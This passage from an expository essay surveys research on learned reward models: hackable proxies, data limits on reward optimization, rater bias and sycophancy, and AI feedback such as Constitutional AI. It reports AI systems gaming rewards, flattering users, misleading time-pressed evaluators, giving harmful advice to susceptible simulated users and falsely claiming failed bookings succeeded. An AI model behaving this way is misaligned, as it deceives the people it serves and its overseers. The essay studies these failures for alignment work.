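A reward model can also err by rewarding a useful step as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight error of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose an agent can reach its goal once every 100 steps, and a reward model gives 5 percent as much credit for each step the agent spends within reach of the goal. An agent that keeps achieving the goal averages about 1 percent of the full reward per step, while one that waits within reach of it averages 5 percent. Raters might easily introduce this error by praising progress, which helped when they did it in the driving game Enduro.

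### Almost every proxy is hackable

An imperfect proxy might still be safe, in the sense that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom seems safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no set of rooms has both a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another set.

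A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic stops being safe when the robot can act at random. One robot might clean the attic 60 percent of the time and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, even though its true reward is 0.6 and the second robot's is 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where policies may randomize, as language models do, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and those that rank them all equal. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases at a constant rate in one direction across the space of policies. If the proxy's direction differs even slightly from the true reward's, some small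 change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, but a learned reward isn't guaranteed to be one.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half is too strong, as they partly acknowledge by calling their definition arguably too strict. No finite set of comparisons can make a reward exactly right, so the definition counts both the best and the worst reward models as hackable. It also counts cases where an excellent policy gets a low score, which does little harm if training never finds that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting policy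 is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the example with three outputs, the best of 16 passes this test, but the best of 20 fails.

### A ceiling set by the amount of data

None of these results gives the number of comparisons that a particular amount of optimization requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias address this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. Raters compare M pairs, which the developers choose in advance, and the policy then picks one of the relevant responses. Its KL divergence from a starting policy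 that takes no account of the rewards can be at most K nats. Its average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof handles the two quantities inside the brackets separately. The limit on optimization holds because the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed under the starting policy. An inequality from information theory then shows that moving K nats from that policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues saw the same square-root growth at the start of their best-of-n curves.

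The limit on data comes from the number of responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

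Aouad and colleagues also prove that developers can get fairly close to this ceiling. If raters compare every pair among √(2M) responses, developers learn the complete order of those responses. For large K and M, choosing by that order gains at least about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model lead to the same ceiling and the same kind of growth.

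The logarithm makes further gains extremely expensive. The table shows the data ceiling if 1 percent of responses are relevant to each prompt.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | KL divergence needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 |
| 3 million | 4.7σ | 11.0 |
| 300 million | 5.6σ | 15.6 |
| 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3σ | 34.8 |

Doubling the highest possible gain from 300,000 comparisons would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, roughly 200 billion times as many. The highest possible gain also depends on p, the fraction of responses that are relevant, which nobody has measured. With 300,000 comparisons, the highest possible gain is 2.9σ if one response in 10,000 is relevant and 5.2σ if all of them are.

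Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For large datasets, each additional nat of useful optimization then takes 2.7 times as many comparisons, so the premise that a learned reward keeps pace with optimization is a demanding one. If KL divergence grows with the square of the training steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, training for twice as long would take a policy from 8.7 to 34.8 nats. The longer run needs only twice the computation, but making full use of it would take the 6.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons in the last row.

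### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of more data in an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of responses per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set, adding whole prompts at each step. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

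This peak rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, that curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation (R² = 0.992), compared with 80 percent for a curve proportional to √M and 57 percent for one proportional to M. The abstract reports a fit of 97 to 99 percent, but that range covers only the error-free labels. When the team randomly changed about a third of the labels, the fit was 95 to 96 percent.

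The experiment is strong evidence that growth is slow, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy had noisy labels. The two curves look alike because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 across the data. They would differ clearly only far beyond that range, where the figure of 6.5 × 10¹⁶ lies. The team also let each curve have its own starting point and slope, so the fit doesn't test the ceiling's height. The team didn't train a policy either. The second optimization method, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, only reweighted responses that the team had already sampled.

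Even if the law is exact, it only limits how high the true reward can rise and doesn't explain why it falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true reward, given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's average score equals its average true reward, however hard developers optimize. Once the policy has gained all it can from the data, its true reward stops rising but doesn't fall. The true reward can fall only if the reward model gives some responses higher scores than its data justify. A developer with few comparisons could therefore avoid the decline by training a more cautious reward model, but this wouldn't let the policy exceed the limit.

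### Do the assumptions favour the reply?

The assumption of independent rewards makes learning from judgements look much less effective than it is. Someone who learns that a chemistry answer is wrong also learns something about every other answer with the same mistake, but in the model a comparison gives no information about responses that raters never saw. If that were literally true, the experiment would have failed, because all 128 test prompts were new and no comparison had included their responses. The proxies still improved the results, so they must have generalized. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalization across prompts. If larger reward models generalize better, p would rise with scale, but by the formula even a rise from 1 percent to 100 percent adds only about 1σ.

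Pretraining supports the reply even more clearly. The formula limits what a learner can learn from the M comparisons when they are its only information about rewards. An actual reward model starts as a language model trained on a great deal of writing about what people consider true, useful or cruel, so it can tell many good responses from bad ones without having seen them compared. The formula therefore cannot rule out large gains from pretraining, which does improve with computation. The limit of σ√(2K) still applies, however much the reward model has learned.

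With independent rewards, M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so choosing the comparisons better can bring developers closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. Comparing every pair among 775 responses takes about 300,000 comparisons. It leaves about 8 responses relevant to a given prompt, and the best of these is worth roughly 1.4σ. A sorting method that uses earlier answers to choose the next pair could rank about 20,000 responses with the same number of error-free comparisons. About 200 of them would be relevant, and the best would be worth about 2.7σ. The independent-reward model leaves out another benefit of choosing comparisons. When rewards are related, new comparisons can focus on the kinds of response that a policy has started to overuse.

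Assuming a normal distribution could make the estimated ceiling too high or too low. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined in detail, the gold rewards had longer tails on the bad side than on the good side. Exceptional responses may therefore be rarer than a normal distribution implies, so the real ceiling could be lower. But if a task has a few extraordinary solutions, like AlphaGo's Move 37, the ceiling could be much higher.

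Other assumptions make the ceiling too high. It assumes the best possible use of the data, which actual reward models don't achieve. The formula also omits the gap between what raters choose and what they would want on reflection.

### How much information would prevent a catastrophe?

A slightly wrong goal might lead a capable agent to do serious damage, not just limit its gains. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a reward must contain to prevent this. They assume that the agent fully understands its environment and is rewarded for outcomes rather than individual actions. They compare a robot that acts at random, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold chosen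 between these two outcomes.

They prove that a reward which keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least D/a bits of information about what people want. Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how much better than an arbitrary goal the reward must be at picking good outcomes. D is divided by a because the reward has to identify a good outcome in each of roughly 1/a different situations. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and if the reward described only one good outcome, the agent probably couldn't reach it.

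Suppose outcomes have values up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal leads to an expected value close to 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons are needed. The 15 million forum votes used to train WorldPM would meet that minimum. If a is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far higher. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

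Like the data law, this theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups whose members all have the same value, so learning the value of one member is enough. The number a becomes the chance of reaching some member of a group. They argue that this chance may still be tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. Much of their argument depends on this claim, because if "the power grid keeps working and nobody gets hurt" counts as one group, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it, and the multiplier would nearly vanish. The requirement therefore depends on whether a reward model can learn such broad categories and apply them correctly to outcomes that nobody has seen.

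Pretraining matters differently for this theorem than for the data law. The bound covers all the information the reward contains about people's preferences, whatever its source, so what a reward model learns from human writing during pretraining counts toward the total. Developers who accept the bound could still hope that pretraining supplies most of the bits.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some combination of reward and optimization level does better than the best uninformed policy, no matter how few bits a designer can supply, as long as uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. The proof shows that a safe and useful level exists, but developers would still have to find it without being able to measure the true reward.

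## What if the raters themselves are wrong?

A reward model can predict its human raters perfectly and still reward the wrong outputs, because it reproduces the mistakes they regularly make. Gao and colleagues could not detect this problem in their experiments because they treated the gold model's score as correct.

When most raters make the same mistake, collecting more comparisons from similar raters makes a reward model more likely to learn it. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user to a right answer that corrects the user. In a set of 100 comparisons of these two answers, the right answer will win a majority about one time in seven, and a reward model trained on that set will rank them correctly by luck. In a set of 10,000, this will almost never happen.

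Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the case where developers have unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. They prove that if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the scores will have the same average bias toward agreement as the raters, measured in log odds. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which recommends training on prohibitions instead of preferences, concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, because it comes from the structure of the signal. That conclusion is fair for more choices from the same raters under the same conditions, but better-informed raters might choose differently.

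### Raters who prefer agreement

The best-studied mistake of this kind leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or unwise. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Its predictions were correct 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

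No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so a policy could gain from either honesty or agreement.

The team then tested cases where the two conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Part of that result may reflect a reasonable dislike of curt answers. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time.

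Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. Five of them judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the belief, so flattery cannot explain their errors. They could not always tell which argument was right. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

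For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. It picked a sycophantic response for about 75 percent of the misconceptions. A reward model that always preferred truthful responses would have picked a sycophantic one for about 25 percent, so Claude 2's reward model often chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

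### A small bias under strong optimization

When the KL penalty is small, a slight preference among raters can become a strong preference in the policy. If 55 percent of raters choose the agreeing answer, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.2, and a policy that starts out evenly split will agree 88 percent of the time after ideal training at β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models have such a gap. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On these prompts, best-of-n sampling made the policy agree with the user more often as n grew. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, it made the policy agree less often and so answer more truthfully.

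The average gap predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only while optimization is weak. Suppose that every correcting response scores 1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and 1 percent score 3, so correcting responses score much higher on average. If the policy starts by agreeing half the time, training at β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement to about 30 percent. Stronger optimization at β = 0.2 raises it to more than 99 percent, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses that score 3. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that training had fixed the problem.

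Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The developer subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response:

λ = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses / average of e^(r/β) over correcting responses),

or zero if this is negative. In the 55 percent example, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. To apply the penalty, however, a developer has to know when the user is wrong and must detect agreement reliably, even if the policy learns to express it indirectly. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

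### Where sycophancy enters training

Studies from 2026 attribute less of models' sycophancy to preference training than researchers had commonly assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. It used three tests of sycophancy: whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it flatters users who ask for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After the earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate example responses, every model's score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training.

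The direction varied even within one model. Preference training made Tülu 3 side with the user on more opinion questions (92.0 percent, up from 84.8) but give up correct answers less often (45.1 percent, down from 50.9). All three finished models were still very sycophantic, siding with the user on more than 90 percent of the opinion questions.

Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than raters' preferences. The two influences are hard to separate, though, because developers often take example responses from existing models. If raters' preferences shaped those models, the raters' bias could reach a new model before its own preference training begins.

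How researchers measure sycophancy explains some of the conflict between studies. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate how strongly a model favors an answer from how far a user's suggestion shifts that preference, measuring both in log odds. If the model favors the right answer by 1 and the suggestion shifts it by 2 toward a wrong one, the model switches. If later training raises the initial preference to 5, the same shift of 2 no longer changes the answer. A lower rate of switching may therefore show only that the model has become more confident, including about its wrong answers.

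Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of five open model families. They found that before any training as assistants, models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But these base models mostly kept their correct answers when a user objected "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released versions gave way more often, dropping more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. Preference training reduced this tendency to give way in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

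The preference data also looks less biased than the early account implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes and Anthropic's comparisons. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A small average bias can still matter under strong optimization, as the 55 percent example shows, but whether training amplifies it depends on the prompt, the raters and the rest of the training.

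These measurements come from open models, most with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They show that recent training recipes have not eliminated sycophancy, but not whether the largest commercial models of 2026 have less of it.

### Evaluators with too little time

If raters approve whatever looks correct, a policy can raise its reward by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

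The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar tests. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training.

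| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more plausible quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

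These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major problems in the experiment's code. The reward models for the question-answering task never received the text the questions were about, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check it. The policy received only a short extract, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

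Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with arena votes, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full text. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompt had therefore also contributed to the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human evaluators.

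Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, but the training had left the question-answering model little to improve except its persuasiveness. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answers are correct. It does not reliably estimate how often normal training misleads people. Developers may face the same situation when they ask for work that nobody can check in the time available.

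### Learning from the user's thumb

Users' judgements cost less than hired raters', and each user can reveal a great deal about themselves to the model they are judging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

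In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and it learned to do so. When only 2 percent of users rated it this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In another scenario, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

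Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained therapist's scores were no worse than the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75 percent of the total. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

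The simulation shows that a policy can learn to give harmful advice even if few users reward it, because a policy that can tell users apart gets more reward by treating them differently. It cannot show how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues note that hired raters are safer from this kind of targeting, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

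In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, including ones to memory and newer data, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

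OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training, so it could not reveal what was wrong with those ratings.

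OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we cannot tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. Still, a company with extensive data on users' preferences released a model that it soon judged to be bad for them.

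### When raters want different things

Raters also disagree because their values differ, in which case neither side is necessarily wrong. Preference data usually does not record who made each choice, so a reward model cannot distinguish a population split 60 to 40 between two answers from one in which each person picks the first answer 60 percent of the time. In both cases it learns a score gap of 0.4. A policy trained at β = 0.1 then gives the more popular answer 98 percent of the time, so in the split population the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers.

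With three or more answers, the majority can lose as well. Suppose a patient asks about a serious illness. Answer A is frank, B is softened and C declines to say. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative. But if raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 70 percent, because everyone prefers B to C.

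A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank answers by their number of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Without C, A would have scored highest. Whether the frank or the softened answer scores higher thus depends on whether raters also saw a third answer that hardly anyone wanted, and more comparisons would not change this.

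A policy can also avoid the conflict by agreeing with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour opposite answers on the same topic when the prompts express opposite views. This may be what everyone wants on a question of taste, but on a question of fact it gives at least one user a false answer. The comparisons alone do not identify which questions are about taste and which are about fact.

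One alternative is to stop looking for a single answer. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities and more control for users. It was also exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. In 2022, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues instead trained language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

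Personalization gives minorities answers closer to their values, but it also gives the policy the information it needs to exploit individuals. Williams and colleagues expect their results to get worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user. Democratic procedures avoid that danger, but someone has to decide whose votes count and how to combine them. Without such procedures, developers decide this implicitly when they recruit raters and choose a loss function.

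### How far better judgement helps

Many of these errors come from the conditions in which raters work, so developers may be able to reduce them. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. Evaluators with three minutes were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even before the model's training. This suggests that time and careful reading matter a great deal, although the researchers did not vary the time limit directly.

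The programmers in the same study had relevant experience, could run code and earned more for correct judgements, but their error rate still rose from 31 to 46 percent. Changing the training signal helped more. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of the flawed rewards, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Consulting more raters about each comparison helps only if they are usually right. If each rater independently chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, a majority of five is correct 84 percent of the time. If each is correct only 45 percent of the time, the majority is correct 41 percent of the time. When a misconception fools most people, majority voting therefore produces the wrong label more consistently than a single rater would.

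Instructions can do more than make raters agree more often. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Without any new labels, the model then selected consistently less sycophantic responses. It had evidently learned more about truthfulness than its ordinary scores reflected, which gives some support to the hope that pretraining supplies knowledge that raters lack. But even with the instruction, it fell well short of a reward model that always preferred truthful responses.

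Shapira and colleagues suggest the cheaper change of having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses. A person who believes a misconception may both write it into the prompt and reward an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this conjecture. Raters could also use AI models to check claims and find errors. None of these experiments compares policies trained on ordinary judgements with policies trained on expert judgements under the same optimization pressure, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain after training.

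## Can AI feedback take the place of human judgement?

AI models can already supply much of the preference data that developers used to buy from people. On tasks such as summarization, human evaluators like policies trained on AI labels about as much as policies trained on human labels. The evidence for AI feedback is much weaker for tasks that people cannot easily check, and for policies optimized heavily against an AI judge.

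The strongest form of the reply relies on AI feedback. Human judgement was the one ingredient of a learned reward that did not get cheaper as computation did. If a model makes the judgements, more computation buys more of them, and larger models may also make better ones. The gain from quantity is modest. By Aouad and colleagues' data law, if labels cost a tenth as much, the same budget buys ten times as many comparisons, which support about 2.3 more nats of useful optimization. The reply therefore depends mostly on whether the judgements get better.

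### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

The researchers started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, which meant it would also help with harmful requests. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to list the ways in which its answer was harmful or illegal, and to rewrite the answer without them. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model repeated this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with a randomly chosen principle guiding each critique and revision.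 The first revision removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

Next, the team fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. This model wrote two responses to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model read the conversation, one principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the preference label. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

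In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. Its probabilities then came out near 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent. A 60 percent preference corresponds to only a small score gap, so no single label could push the scores of two responses far apart.

Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. The constitutional models also almost never evaded a question, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss anything controversial. But the comparison was uneven, because the evaluators were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The workers who had earlier supplied the human labels had no such instruction and tended to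 reward evasion. Part of the advantage may come from better instructions rather than a better judge. Even that would favour AI feedback in practice, since Anthropic could change its criteria by editing a few sentences instead of collecting the labels again.

The experiment still relied on people for part of the reward, because the reward model also learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, roughly 43 percent of its data. Policies trained for too long still overoptimized the reward, becoming harsh or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

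Bai and colleagues write that AI supervision may be enough for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities grow in proportion to theirs and the supervisor itself stays aligned. They had some evidence about the supervisor's abilities. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger language models did better, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

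### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared human and AI labels, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They took existing sets of response pairs and trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Because the order of the responses tends to affect a language model's choice, they ran PaLM 2 on each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller policy, and people judged the outputs.

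| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences could be due to chance, and evaluators had no clear preference in head-to-head comparisons of the two policies. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. AI labels did better on harmlessness even though they matched the original human choices only about 70 percent of the time, so agreement with the first set of raters is evidently a poor guide to what later evaluators will prefer.

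Larger models were better labelers. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices 62.7 percent of the time, the middle one 73.8 percent and the largest 78.0 percent. Lee and colleagues compare the largest model's result with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among human labelers, but the comparison favors the model because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

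A policy trained with the smallest labeler still produced summaries that won 68 percent of comparisons with the starting policy's, against 71 percent with the largest labeler. This is probably because a reward model averages over many labels, so random mistakes largely cancel out and consistent ones remain. In another test, the starting policy scored its own responses during training, with no separate reward model, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66 percent of the time on helpfulness. A model's own feedback can therefore improve its responses in people's judgement, presumably because the model recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them.

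An ordinary person can evaluate these tasks in a few minutes, and the evaluators may have shared the weaknesses of the raters discussed above. The results show that AI feedback can replace crowdworkers where crowdworkers are adequate. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a labeler's biases, and they recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Spending more computation on each judgement

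A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model can produce a different argument on each run, which gives developers a new way to use computation. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several sampled arguments made the labels worse. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at DeepSeek so that repeated runs would help.

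One 27-billion-parameter judge model first writes the principles that matter for the prompt, then critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10. Its training began with sample judgements that had picked the right response, leaving out cases so easy that the model always got them right. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge with +1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 when it did not. To judge a set of responses, the system runs the judge many times and adds up the scores. A second reward model can also rate the judgements, so that only the better half count.

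| Judgements per comparison | Average benchmark score | With poor judgements filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight judgements. As with majority votes among human raters, repetition cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Adding the filter helped more than quadrupling the number of votes did, because it provided a second opinion. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model, so more computation at judging time can substitute for a larger model.

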